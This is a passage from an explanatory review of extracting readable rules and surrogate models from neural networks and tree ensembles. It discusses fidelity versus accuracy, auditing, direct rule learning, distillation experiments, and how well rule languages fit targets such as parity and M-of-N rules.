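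The developers explain that networks often make mistakes on new cases because similar cases were rare or noisy in the training data. A tree trained on the network's answers to the same data gets little information about what the network does on other cases. NN2Rules reads the network's weights instead, so it doesn't depend on the data.

This completeness makes the lists long. For the income data, the full list has 12,802 rules. Memorising every positive training example would take about a seventh as many, because the training set contains only 1,793 distinct combinations of features with a positive answer.

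Exact extraction also works for random forests, which take a majority vote among many decision trees. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) look for the smallest single tree that gives the same answer as a forest on every possible input. The forest's thresholds divide the inputs into boxes, and the vote is constant inside each box. The algorithm builds the best tree for a large box from the best trees for the smaller boxes within it. The problem is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves all large instances in a reasonable time. Even checking that a given tree matches a forest is NP-hard.

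Vidal and colleagues used forests of ten trees, each at most three levels deep. For a breast cancer dataset, a forest had 61 leaves (end points) on average. The shallowest single tree that matched the forest everywhere had 2,279, and even the exact tree with the fewest leaves had 890. Many of these leaves covered inputs that were not close to any training record. When they removed such branches from the shallowest trees, 36 leaves remained, but the trees were no longer guaranteed to match the forest, so accuracy could rise or fall. It fell from 95.3% to 94.6% on the breast cancer data, rose from 74.6% to 75.0% on a diabetes dataset, and stayed the same on the other four.

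*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues briefly against explanatory surrogates in general, on the grounds that if one fully captured the black box, its predictions would be the same and nobody would need the black box. The exact methods show that full agreement is possible for small models, but this doesn't settle the matter, because a list of 12,802 rules is hardly easier to understand than the network. Making the list readable usually means leaving something out, which again raises the question of which mistakes the surrogate hides.

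### High fidelity without accuracy

Zhou's concern was that accurate rules may describe the network badly. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, looked at the opposite case, in which a surrogate follows its network closely but predicts badly. He compared three models on each task: a neural network that outputs a number, a linear surrogate that he fitted to the network's outputs, and a linear baseline that he fitted to the data directly. A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Eshbaugh measured fidelity by

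1 − (average of (f(x) − g(x))²) / (variance of f(x))

where f is the network and g the surrogate. This is the statistic known as R². It equals 1 if the surrogate matches the network perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always giving the network's average output. He used R² for accuracy too, with the true values in place of the network's outputs.

The first task, a check on the method, was to predict x·sin(x) plus some noise for x between −4 and 4, a curve that no straight line fits. The network reached an R² of 0.98, while the linear surrogate and the linear baseline both scored about −0.01. Fidelity was also about −0.01. On the second task, predicting medical insurance costs, fidelity was 0.92. The network had an R² of 0.87, the linear baseline 0.78, and the surrogate only 0.67. The surrogate thus matched the network closely but predicted costs worse than a linear model trained without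 the network.

The surrogate's fidelity was 0.92, meaning it missed 0.08 of the variation in the network's outputs. The network's whole advantage over the linear baseline was 0.09, so the missed variation could include nearly everything that made the network worth using.

That explains why the surrogate loses the network's advantage, but not why it falls so far below the baseline. If the network gave exactly the average cost for each kind of person, the best linear fit to the network and the best linear fit to the data would be the same model. The gap of 0.11 must come from errors in the network that follow a linear pattern, or from differences between the cases used for fitting and for testing. Linear errors alone can't plausibly explain the gap, because if the surrogate were the exact best linear fit to the network on the test cases, a linear correction would raise the network's R² from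 0.87 to at least 0.98. Eshbaugh gives no error range for the insurance figures, so the size of the gap deserves less weight than its direction.

The third task was to predict house prices in California. He trained the models on districts in the middle 80% of the income range and also tested them on the poorest and richest tenths. The errors in the table are root-mean-square errors, so lower is better.

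| Test cases | Fidelity | Network error | Surrogate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% of incomes | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity was almost the same for middle and highest incomes, yet the surrogate was much worse than the network for middle incomes and better for the highest. Someone who knew only the fidelity score could not have told these two cases apart.

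Eshbaugh's results show that fidelity doesn't measure accuracy, but they don't show that a logical surrogate of a good network will predict badly when the target is a logical rule. His surrogates were all linear, and on the first two tasks the network's advantage over the baseline indicates that the target was something a linear model couldn't express. When the rule language can express the target, the 2e bound applies to yes-or-no tasks, and a surrogate that closely follows an accurate teacher can't be very inaccurate.

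### What an auditor stands to miss

Auditors examine a model to find its errors, so they most need to see the cases where a surrogate is likely to improve on the black box it imitates. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) warns that if a tenth of a surrogate's explanations are incorrect, one can trust neither the explanations nor the black box. The problem is worse if most of those incorrect explanations are for cases the black box gets wrong, because the surrogate then makes the model look better than it is.

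A surrogate can also suggest faults that its teacher lacks. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, ProPublica should not have inferred that COMPAS used the same features as the linear model. A surrogate may use one feature, such as race, where its teacher uses others that are correlated with it, just as the pool's tree relied on age while the network relied on the pensioner's card.

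Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested audits on models with known faults. They trained eight models on data from a stroke trial to predict patients' outcomes, and made three flawed copies of each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of an established risk factor, and some had a sudden, medically implausible step at a certain age, blood pressure or delay since the stroke. In the subgroup copies, a patient whose predicted risk should have been 50% got a prediction of 27%. The subgroups contained 6% to 13% of the patients.

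For comparison, Liu and Yang used an analyst's formula with 42 terms to imitate each model. It had smooth curves for age, blood pressure and delay, separate effects for the other features, and two interactions. Such a formula can only approximate a sudden step with a slope, and it has no terms for most of the subgroups. Its average R² against the models was still 0.959. Liu and Yang did not ask anyone to find the flaws from this formula alone, but its form suggests that a reader would have missed many of them despite the high score.

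The auditor in the study was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, which could query each model but not look inside it. It wrote longer surrogates, with a median of 128 terms and an average R² of 0.976, and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws. Both queried the models directly, so the result doesn't show that reading a surrogate would have been enough. The language model also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of these described real but small steps, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something not in the model, so an auditor has to confirm each suspected fault on the model itself.

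A more accurate surrogate can become useful again if the auditor can query the teacher and compares the two models, instead of reading the surrogate as a description of the teacher. In the invented example where the surrogate is 96% accurate, the teacher is wrong on 80 of the 1,000 cases. The two models disagree on 60 cases, and the teacher is wrong on 50 of them, so the auditor can find most of the teacher's mistakes by checking only the disagreements. This comparison doesn't reveal the 30 mistakes that the models share, which are the most likely to follow a rule. The auditor also needs correct labels, or knowledge of the subject, to decide which model is right.

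### Replacing the teacher with its rules

An obvious reply to Zhou's objection is that the owner can replace the network with the rules if they are more accurate and easier to read. The pool's manager can use the tree at the gate, and the 67-year-olds will get in free. It no longer matters that the tree misdescribed the network, because the network is no longer in use. An inspector can look for any remaining mistakes by reading the tree.

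The reply works only for someone who can replace the model. As Liu and Yang point out, a commercial model is often accessible only through an interface that returns predictions. A hospital or regulator may therefore have an excellent set of rules and still be dealing with patients whom the original model has assessed. Replacement doesn't help with past decisions either. A visitor whom the network overcharged on a Monday last year needs to know what the network did, and the correct tree would show the right price, as if the overcharge had never happened. A scientist who wants to know what a network has learned has the same problem, because an improved version is a different model.

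The owner also needs evidence that the rules are better in the cases where they will operate. A surrogate that is more accurate overall can still make new mistakes, such as the 10 in the invented example that only the surrogate makes, and these may affect people whom the network treated correctly. If the rules are reliable only for some inputs, the owner can replace the network for those inputs alone. Vidal and Ferry describe hybrid models in which readable rules handle a defined region of cases and a black box handles the rest. The black box still needs an audit for the cases it handles.

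Fidelity is irrelevant to whether the surrogate should replace the black box. The owner must compare both models with correct answers, which are also what one needs to learn rules without a network.

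## The view that the rule should be learned from the data directly

The pool manager's colleague could have fitted the tree to the records of past visits instead of to the network. If the truth is a short rule that a tree can express, the network seems unnecessary, and it adds its own mistakes, such as the one about Mondays.

### Rudin's case against the detour

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the general case for using an interpretable model instead of a black box in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age or number of past arrests, complex classifiers often do no better than short rule lists or simple formulas. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on any fixed dataset.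 Interpretable models helped her team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose. The most accurate models they ended up with were also simple.

Rudin argues that if a hidden pattern is strong enough to improve a black box's predictions, an interpretable model might find and use it too, provided the researcher chooses a kind of model that can express the pattern. She is answering defenders of black boxes, who say that these models find hidden patterns.

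Her main example is COMPAS, the reoffending tool described above, which uses more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS learned three rules from records in Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The rules and COMPAS have similar rates of correct and false alarms. The example shows that rules learned directly from data can match a black box, although experts designed this one by hand. It doesn't show that direct learning can recover a true logical rule, because nobody knows the true rule for reoffending, if there is one.

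CORELS searches for the rule list g that minimises

(share of training labels that g gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in g)

To learn a rule from the data directly, a researcher can take Vidal and Ferry's expression for fitting a surrogate g to a teacher f, L(g, f) + λR(g), and replace the teacher's answers with the recorded labels. The rule language, the search and the penalty can stay the same. With λ = 0.01, a rule is included only if it corrects at least 1% of the training cases.

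Rudin concedes that the search is hard. Older tree learners such as C4.5 add one condition at a time and may use 200 conditions when five would be enough. CORELS found the best possible list for the Florida data in under a minute, but no known method does this for every dataset.

### The baseline as a control

Rudin wrote about explanations, not about surrogates that outperform their teachers, but her argument changes how one should read such a result. Let b be a label-trained baseline in the same rule language as the surrogate g, and let f be the teacher. Then

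accuracy of g − accuracy of f = (accuracy of b − accuracy of f) + (accuracy of g − accuracy of b)

A surrogate's lead over its teacher combines what the rule language achieves without a teacher and what the teacher adds. The surrogate can win by ten points even when the teacher adds nothing or makes it worse. In that case the researcher has found a good rule language and didn't need the network.

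The brackets can also have opposite signs. On Craven and Shavlik's heart disease task, the better label-trained tree scored 9.9 points below the network. Learning from the network added 7.2 points, which left the surrogate 2.7 points behind it.

Rudin proposes that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Studies of distillation, which fits a simpler model to a trained one, could likewise report the accuracy of a rule learned directly from the labels. This baseline needs as much care as the surrogate, because a weak search for the rule makes learning from any black box look useful.

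### Direct learners on the MONKS problems

The MONKS problems allow a cleaner test than predicting reoffending, because their rules are known. In the third problem, a figure is a monk if its jacket is green and it holds a sword, or if its jacket is not blue and its body is not octagonal. Some of the training labels are deliberately wrong. *Learning with Differentiable Algorithms* (2022) lists the accuracy of three symbolic learners that did not use a neural network.

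| Learner | First problem | Second problem | Third problem (noisy labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID3 (tree) | 98.6% | 67.9% | 94.4% |
| C4.5 (tree) | 100% | 70.4% | 100% |
| CN2 (rules) | 100% | 69.0% | 89.1% |

C4.5 and CN2 are both perfect on the first problem, so a teacher could not improve their accuracy. C4.5 is also perfect on the third, despite the wrong labels. All three learners do poorly on the second problem. Its rule is that exactly two of six statements are true, which holds for 142 of the 432 figures, so a model that always predicts "no" scores 67.1%. The best of the three learners scores about three points higher.

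Towell and Shavlik's extracted rules recovered the second target, but this doesn't show that a network was necessary. Their rules could count how many conditions were true, which ordinary trees can't do in one step, and their networks started from damaged copies of the correct answer. The right control would be a learner trained directly on the labels that can count conditions in the same way and starts from the same damaged copies.

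In some recent systems, the trained network is itself the rule. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* trains a network on the labels while pushing its weights towards −1, 0 and 1, values at which a unit can compute an exact AND or OR in a many-valued logic. On the third MONKS problem, the trained network reads as "not (body shape or jacket colour)" and scores 97.2%. The paper describes this as the true rule, but it is probably only half of it. "Jacket not blue and body not octagonal" is wrong on exactly 12 of the 432 figures, those with an octagonal body, a green jacket and a sword, which gives the same 97.2% accuracy.

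### Can a teacher clean up noisy labels?

One reply from supporters of distillation is that a network can average out errors in the labels before the rules are fitted. Suppose a rival rule differs from the target on five training records, and each label has a 20% chance of being wrong. The rival fits those records better if at least three of the five labels are wrong, which happens about 6% of the time. With many rivals, at least one is likely to fit better by chance. A network that has learned from similar records may give the right answer on most of the five, and rules fitted to its answers would then avoid the rival.

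*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) tested this view by evolving one group of rule sets on the original labels and another on a network's answers, with the same settings. The system is unrelated to the 1995 one of the same name. It builds on EVOTER, a program that recombines and alters a population of 100 rule sets over 200 generations, favouring those that match the most target answers. Each rule joins comparisons with AND and votes for a class, and a default rule covers the remaining cases.

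They used three medical datasets, on breast cancer, heart disease and diabetes. For each, they trained on the patients in the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the distribution and also tested on the rest, who had extreme values on some measurement. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs, in per cent. "Labels" means rules evolved on the labels, and "distilled" means rules evolved on the network's answers.

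| Dataset and split | Middle: network | Middle: labels | Middle: distilled | Extremes: network | Extremes: labels | Extremes: distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 80% | 100.0 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 75.9 | 89.2 | 90.9 |
| Breast cancer, 90% | 97.9 | 91.9 | 93.8 | 88.7 | 90.8 | 93.8 |
| Breast cancer, 95% | 92.5 | 87.5 | 89.9 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 93.3 |
| Heart disease, 80% | 88.8 | 89.8 | 90.0 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 82.9 |
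| Heart disease, 90% | 88.0 | 86.8 | 87.6 | 74.4 | 81.5 | 84.4 |
| Heart disease, 95% | 90.2 | 89.1 | 88.6 | 71.9 | 83.2 | 85.7 |
| Diabetes, 80% | 74.9 | 72.7 | 72.0 | 69.2 | 67.9 | 70.0 |
| Diabetes, 90% | 72.6 | 70.8 | 71.2 | 69.7 | 68.8 | 70.6 |
| Diabetes, 95% | 72.6 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 71.7 | 70.5 | 70.8 |

The network beat the distilled rules in eight of the nine splits for patients in the middle range. For patients with extreme values, the distilled rules beat the network in seven of the nine splits, and the label-trained rules beat it in five. The largest exception is breast cancer with the 95% split, where the network scored 98.7% on the extreme patients and the distilled rules scored 93.3%. That dataset has 569 records, so its outer 5% is about 28 patients, and the gap amounts to one or two of them.

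Averaged over the nine splits, the distilled rules beat the network on extreme patients by 4.9 points, and the label-trained rules beat it by 3.4. Most of the gain therefore comes from the rule language, and learning from the network adds about 1.5 points. The distilled rules beat the label-trained ones fairly consistently, in eight of the nine splits. Kodavanti and colleagues conclude that the network acts as a regulariser, keeping the rules from fitting chance patterns in the data.

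Their next experiment suggests that rewarding short rules can replace the teacher as a regulariser. They evolved both groups again, this time rewarding short rule sets as well as accurate ones. The average number of conditions per rule set fell from between 39 and 197 to between 1.5 and 14. Averaged over the splits, the label-trained rules improved from 81.0% to 82.8% on extreme patients, while the distilled rules improved only from 82.5% to 82.6%. The label-trained rules now beat the network in seven of nine splits, as the distilled ones did, and the distilled rules beat the label-trained ones in only four.

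These differences are small, and Kodavanti and colleagues plot standard deviations but report no significance tests. The network was also plain, with no stated protection against overfitting. Towell and Shavlik's rules lost their clear lead once the networks were better trained, and the same could happen here. Above all, nobody knows a true logical rule for any of the three diseases. The study can therefore show that rules predict recorded diagnoses better than a network does for unusual patients, but not that they recovered a true rule the network missed.

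### Asking the teacher more questions

A dataset contains a fixed number of labelled cases, but a trained network will label any input, which can make the rule easier to learn. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, describes efficient algorithms for learning decision trees, finite automata and several kinds of logical formula when the learner can choose its own queries. Like the method of Weiss and colleagues, these algorithms request labels for single inputs and check whether a proposed rule is correct for every input, receiving a counterexample if it is not.

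Angluin's 1988 algorithm learns any OR of ANDs that contains no "not". Suppose the target is "(A and B) or C". The algorithm first guesses that the answer is always "no" and receives a counterexample, such as the case where A, B and D are true. It then switches off one feature at a time and asks whether the answer is still "yes". The answer becomes "no" without A, so A goes back on, and the same happens with B. The answer is still "yes" without D, so D stays off. This leaves "A and B", and the next counterexample leads to C. Finding each AND takes at most one question per feature.

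However, the answers come from the teacher, not the target. If the teacher wrongly outputs "yes" when only A and D are true, the algorithm keeps B off and learns "A and D". Further counterexamples add "A and B" and then C, and the final formula reproduces the teacher exactly, including its one mistake. Thorough questioning therefore pushes fidelity towards 100%, where the surrogate cannot outperform its teacher.

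Kodavanti and colleagues also replaced the original patients with the same number of synthetic ones, drawing each measurement at random from its range, and evolved rules on the network's predictions for them. Accuracy on the middle patients fell in all nine splits, by an average of 3.8 points, and was always lower than that of the label-trained rules. On extreme patients it fell in eight splits and stayed the same in one, with an average loss of 2.3 points. The researchers attribute the loss to regions where the network had little training data and was often wrong. Adding more random patients would sample those regions more densely but would not make the network more accurate there.

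An owner who has lost the data may have no alternative to learning the rule from the black-box model. An owner who still has the data can query the model on real inputs, or ask someone who knows the correct answers about a few well-chosen cases, as the pool's manager could do by calling the previous manager.

### Graded answers and smoother teachers

A label is "yes" or "no", while a network usually outputs a number between 0 and 1. When outcomes are partly random, one such number can replace many labels. For example, if a certain kind of patient recovers 90% of the time, estimating that rate from records alone, give or take three points, takes about 100 such patients, while an accurate teacher network provides it in one output.

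The teacher network's probabilities help less when the target is a logical rule, because every correct answer is then yes or no. They can still show where the teacher is unsure. If the pool's network gives 67-year-olds a 55% chance of paying on Mondays and a 2% chance on Tuesdays, the Monday answer will tend to have little effect on a surrogate fitted with more weight on confident answers. The 2026 NeuroRule study rounds the network's outputs to yes or no, so it doesn't test whether the probabilities help.

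Symbolic regression uses the teacher's numerical outputs. Dhar, Fong and Motani (2026) argue in *Teaching the Teacher* that ordinary networks make poor teachers because their outputs change too sharply for a short formula to follow. They measured how strongly the output changes when the inputs change slightly. On California house prices, this sensitivity averaged 34.9 for a standard network and 0.63 for a formula fitted directly to the data.

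Their remedy was to penalise steep changes while training the teacher. The Jacobian penalty limits the slope at the training points, and the Lipschitz penalty limits it everywhere. The smoother teachers are less accurate; on the California data, one Jacobian setting lowered the network's R² from 0.77 to 0.56. Yet formulas fitted to them were better than formulas fitted to standard teachers on all 20 datasets, over 50 trials each. Dhar and colleagues report average gains in R² of 0.053 for the Jacobian penalty and 0.036 for the Lipschitz penalty. The median gain for the Jacobian penalty is smaller, near 0.03, because three datasets improved by more than 0.2.

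A worse teacher can produce a better surrogate if its mistakes make it easier to imitate. It is harder to tell whether the teacher was needed at all, because the results for the 20 datasets compare one kind of teacher with another and include no formulas fitted directly to the data. Dhar and colleagues give scores for direct symbolic regression on only two datasets, an R² of 0.43 for California house prices and 0.10 for concrete strength, and they compare these with the networks' scores rather than those of the distilled formulas. They also report that smoothed teachers led to better formulas than the data did when they used PySR, a stronger search program, but only on one dataset and without a table of scores.

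The direct baseline may also have been weak. The main search ran for just 10 generations and could use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. One of the 20 datasets, Friedman #1, comes from a known formula that includes a sine. The best distilled formulas reached an R² of 0.59 on it, so the search did not recover the known formula with either kind of teacher.

### Structure that is cheaper to extract than to learn

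The replies so far concern the quality of the teacher's answers. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, argues instead that finding a compact rule in data can take an impractical amount of computation, but that the rule may be easy to extract from a network that has already learned it.

He compares two problems. In the standard theory of learning, an algorithm receives random inputs x₁, …, xₙ with their correct labels. In his version, it receives the inputs and the whole teacher f, including the weights, and must output a model g from the chosen language such that

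probability that g(x) ≠ f(x) is at most ε

and it must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. Extraction defined this way is never harder than learning f from examples, because the algorithm can always use f to label the inputs and then learn as usual.

His simplest case is a rule that depends on only k of d yes-or-no features. Researchers conjecture that the number of steps needed to learn such a rule from noisy examples grows like d to the power k, which is ten billion when five of 100 features matter. If a network already computes the rule, one can take two inputs that it answers differently and change half of the features on which they differ, to see which half contains a change that matters. Repeating this about seven times isolates one relevant feature. After finding all five this way, one queries the network on their 32 combinations.

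Decision trees are harder because finding the smallest tree is NP-hard in general, even with unlimited questions. Boix-Adserà therefore looks inside the network and makes two assumptions. The first is that the network computes a decision tree exactly. The second is a form of the linear representation hypothesis, which says that for every path starting at the top of the tree, a weighted sum of the network's internal activations, with weights that are not too large, equals 1 when the input follows that path and 0 otherwise.

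Under these assumptions, he proves that an algorithm can extract an equally small tree that agrees with the network to within ε. For inputs drawn uniformly at random, its running time grows polynomially with the number of features d, the tree size s and the size of the network. For other distributions, it also grows like 2 to the power of the tree's depth. The best known method for learning a tree of size s from examples takes time of about d to the power log s, and may return a much larger tree.

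The algorithm starts with the empty condition and extends it one test at a time. It checks whether a weighted sum of activations can reproduce each new AND and drops those that fail. It assembles the best tree from the ANDs that remain. Boix-Adserà tested it on networks he had trained on random trees with 100 features, five trees for each depth from two to five. With a wide enough search, it recovered every tree up to depth four. At depth five, it recovered four of the five exactly and matched the last on 97% of inputs, after checking about 0.02% of the possible ANDs.

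This answers Rudin only in part. The saving applies to extraction, and someone must first train the network. Boix-Adserà used 100,000 labelled examples for the shallower trees and a million for the deepest. He also notes that networks learn rules with k relevant features in about the conjectured minimum time, so using a network does not avoid the hard part of learning the rule. Someone who receives a network that another organisation has trained does benefit from the saving.

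The theorem also doesn't address whether a surrogate can be more accurate than its teacher. It measures error against the network and assumes that the network already computes a tree, so a faithful extraction copies that tree's mistakes. His result on data has the same limit. If the language can match every possible teacher arbitrarily closely, a number of unlabelled inputs proportional to log(1/δ)/ε is enough, however rich the language is. A surrogate that corrects its teacher belongs to the other case, where no rule in the language matches the teacher perfectly, and he shows that extraction may then need many more inputs.

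### When nobody has labels

Learning a rule directly from data requires correct answers, and for some tasks nobody has recorded any. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson, 2026) studies a simulated warehouse robot that freezes when something unexpected blocks its path. A supervisor has to decide whether the robot should plan a new route, wait or call a human. Ceder and colleagues used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, as the supervisor and built a decision tree from its answers. The tree handles situations it already has a trusted rule for, and the language model handles the rest.

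After 200 practice layouts, the finished trees ran without the language model on 20 new layouts, all of which the robot fails without a supervisor. Over three runs, the trees handled an average of 18.3 of the 20 correctly, against 16.3 for the language model on its own. Speed may explain much of the difference. The trees answer almost at once, whereas the language model's decisions took effect nearly eight control cycles, or about a second and a half, after the report they were based on. The trees' lead is therefore weak evidence that they had corrected bad decisions.

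The full method corrected some mistakes, but it used more than imitation. After each practice run, the simulator replayed the episode without one of the supervisor's interventions and recorded whether the robot then did worse, the same or better. The tree had a rule, learned from the language model, to wait behind every moving pedestrian. The robot always started moving again afterwards, so the rule looked successful. The replays showed that ten of these waits were unnecessary or harmful and none were needed, so the system dropped the rule. On 100 further layouts, trees built by imitation alone handled 92 correctly, and trees built with replays handled 94.7.

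The replays provide labels that don't depend on the language model's judgement, so one could in principle train a tree on them directly, but Ceder and colleagues did not test this. Their other baseline, a set of rules written by hand for these situations, got 18 of the 20 layouts and 95 of the 100 right. The designers didn't need a teacher or data for situations they could foresee. Ceder and colleagues expect the language model to matter more for physical robots, which will meet situations that nobody wrote a rule for.

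## Does the surrogate's language fit the form of the target?

The filtering argument works only if the rule language contains the target and few other rules close to it. The surrogate has to make mistakes of its own if the language is too narrow, and can copy the teacher's mistakes if it is too wide. In the sixteen-case example, the target was "A and B", and Teacher 1 was wrong on 1100 and 0011. The table gives the rule that best fits this teacher in each of four languages of increasing size.

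| Rule language | Surrogate | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four single features and "always false" | Always false | 12/16 | 12/16 |
| The eleven rules used earlier | A and B | 14/16 | 16/16 |
| The eleven rules plus "A and B and (C or D)" | A and B and (C or D) | 15/16 | 15/16 |
| All 65,536 possible rules | The teacher itself | 16/16 | 14/16 |

With the smallest language, the surrogate is less accurate than the teacher. The third language has only one more rule than the second, but that rule is enough to make the surrogate repeat the teacher's mistake on 1100.

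The 2e bound can be extended to languages that lack the target. Let a be the share of cases on which the best available rule differs from the target, and e the teacher's error rate. That best rule differs from the teacher on at most a + e of the cases, so the surrogate, which is the closest rule to the teacher, does too. Adding the teacher's own errors gives

a ≤ d(g, h) ≤ a + 2e

The surrogate can therefore beat the teacher only if a is smaller than e. If the teacher is 80% accurate, a rough approximation to the target may be good enough. If the teacher is 99% accurate, the surrogate's language must contain a rule that is more than 99% accurate.

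### Counting and parity

The target "at least 3 of these 5 features are true" is a single M-of-N rule. Written as an OR of ANDs, it needs ten ANDs, one for each choice of three features, and the smallest decision tree for it has 20 leaves. "At least 10 of 20" needs 184,756 ANDs. A list that keeps only five of the ten ANDs for "3 of 5" is wrong on at least five of the 32 possible inputs. If all inputs are equally common, the list is at most about 84% accurate, so it can't beat a teacher that is more accurate than that.

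A researcher could allow ten conjunctions, but the surrogate could then express many rules besides the target. Over five features, there are 80 counting rules of the form "at least m of these", while ORs of up to ten ANDs can express more than 7,500 different rules, even without using "not". Some of these differ from the target on only one input. If the network wrongly answers "no" when only A, B and C are true, deleting "A and B and C" from the list reproduces that mistake and changes nothing else. Among the 80 counting rules, the one closest to the target differs from it on six of the 32 inputs. A surrogate limited to counting rules therefore corrects any one or two mistakes. This may partly explain why M-of-N rules did well in Towell and Shavlik's experiments.

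Parity is a harder case. The parity of n features is "yes" if an odd number of them are true. Changing any one feature changes the answer, so every conjunction has to mention all n of them. The rule needs 2^(n−1) conjunctions or a tree with 2^n leaves. For ten features, that is 512 conjunctions or 1,024 leaves. A two-state automaton computes the same function. An incomplete tree is also much less useful for parity than for "3 of 5". If all inputs are equally common, a path that skips any feature is right half the time, so a tree that tests only nine of the ten features is no better than guessing.

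Tree learners have a further problem with parity because they choose one test at a time. Brutzkus, Daniely and Malach (2019), in *ID3 Learns Juntas for Smoothed Product Distributions*, analyse the standard learner ID3, which picks the feature with the largest gain. Write p for the share of "yes" answers among the examples at a branch, p₁ for the share among those where the feature is true, p₀ for the share where it is false, and q for how often the feature is true. Then

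gain = C(p) − [q·C(p₁) + (1 − q)·C(p₀)]

where C measures how mixed the answers are. It is zero when all the answers are the same. For the parity of two or more features on evenly distributed inputs, p, p₁ and p₀ are all one half, so the gain is zero for every feature, relevant or not. In a real sample, chance determines the first split.

The problem largely disappears if the features are unevenly distributed. If two features are each true 80% of the time, the answer to their parity is "yes" in 32% of cases, but in 20% of those where the first feature is true and 80% of those where it is false. With C(p) = 4p(1 − p), the gain from splitting on the first feature is 0.23. Brutzkus and colleagues prove that ID3 learns the parity of about log n out of n features exactly, with high probability and from a reasonable number of examples, as long as no feature's frequency is too close to one half,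 zero or one. For larger parities, no tree of reasonable size approximates the target well.

Anyone who can query the teacher can use this result by choosing uneven inputs, which give a greedy learner a gain to follow. But the teacher may be less accurate on such inputs, as it was on random patients in the 2026 NeuroRule experiment.

### Features matter as much as connectives

The choice of features can make a rule long even if the language has the right connectives. Suppose the pool's records listed the date of each visit but not the day of the week. The rule for visitors over 65 would still be correct, but a tree could only separate weekdays from weekends by splitting the dates before and after each weekend, which takes about 100 tests per year. Adding the day of the week as a feature replaces those tests with one.

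A neural network builds its own features in its hidden layers, between the inputs and the output, and several extraction methods use these features. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) presents a method called ECLAIRE. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE fits rules that predict the network's answer from that layer's activations. It then fits rules that predict from the inputs when each of the first rules applies, and pools the results.

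*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) compared four extraction methods on several tasks, including XOR, the parity of two conditions, and MAGIC, a particle-physics dataset with no known rule. The methods included C5.0, the successor to C4.5, which learned only from the network's outputs, and CGXPlain, an earlier method by Hemker and colleagues.

| Method | XOR accuracy | XOR fidelity | XOR rules | MAGIC accuracy | MAGIC rules |
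|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5.0 | 52.6% | 53.0% | 1 | 82.8% | 57.8 |
| ECLAIRE | 91.8% | 91.4% | 87.0 | 84.6% | 392.2 |
| CGXPlain | 96.7% | 92.4% | 3.6 | 84.4% | 7.4 |
| NeuroLogic | 89.6% | 90.3% | 10.8 | 84.6% | 6.0 |

A tree with four leaves can express XOR, so C5.0's language was broad enough. C5.0 most likely failed because no first split had a clear gain.

The CGXPlain figures also imply that its rules beat the network. The rules were wrong on 3.3% of the XOR cases and disagreed with the network on 7.6%. If both averages refer to the same test cases, the network was wrong on at least 4.3%, so the rules were at least one point more accurate. This is only weak evidence for filtering, because this margin is smaller than the variation between runs and the comparison leaves out the network's accuracy. The result fits the theory, though, since the target is compact and the most accurate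 method also used few rules.

*xDNN(ASP)* (2026) gives an extreme example of how hidden features can shorten a rule. In a network that computes XOR, C5.0 needed only one test on one hidden unit. The answer is 0 if the unit's activation is at most −0.372, and 1 otherwise. But the rule is short only because most of the XOR computation is already contained in that activation. A reader who doesn't know what the unit responds to learns little from the rule. A surrogate built on the teacher's own features can also inherit their mistakes. If the unit is wrong about some input, a threshold on it will usually be wrong too.

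Geng and colleagues therefore separate finding hidden features from translating them. Their method, NeuroLogic, picks units whose activation separates one class from the rest and treats whether each unit's activation exceeds a threshold as a true-or-false condition. A second step describes each condition in terms of the inputs. For text, it can hide a keyword and check whether the condition switches from true to false. This translation is itself a surrogate, so it also needs a suitable language.

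### Programs from recurrent networks

Some targets have no short formula over their inputs but have a short algorithm. In binary addition, the tenth digit of the sum from the right can depend on 20 input digits, yet the same simple step produces every digit. Michaud and colleagues extracted this step from a recurrent network with MIPS, the program-synthesis method described earlier.

MIPS first searched for the smallest network that solved the task, training five networks of each size and keeping only those with perfect test accuracy. It then rewrote the network's internal state in simpler coordinates, which leaves its answers almost unchanged, and rounded any weight within 0.01 of a whole number to that number. For binary addition, about 10,000 recorded states formed four tight clusters, enough to represent two bits. Of the 24 ways to match the clusters to the values of two bits, MIPS chose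 the one that gave the shortest program.

In the resulting program, the two bits are the current digit of the sum and the carry. The program updates both using the two input digits and the old carry. The new digit is 1 if an odd number of these three bits are 1, which is a parity rule. The new carry is 1 if at least two of them are 1, which is an M-of-N rule. Both rules are short because they involve only three bits. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly.

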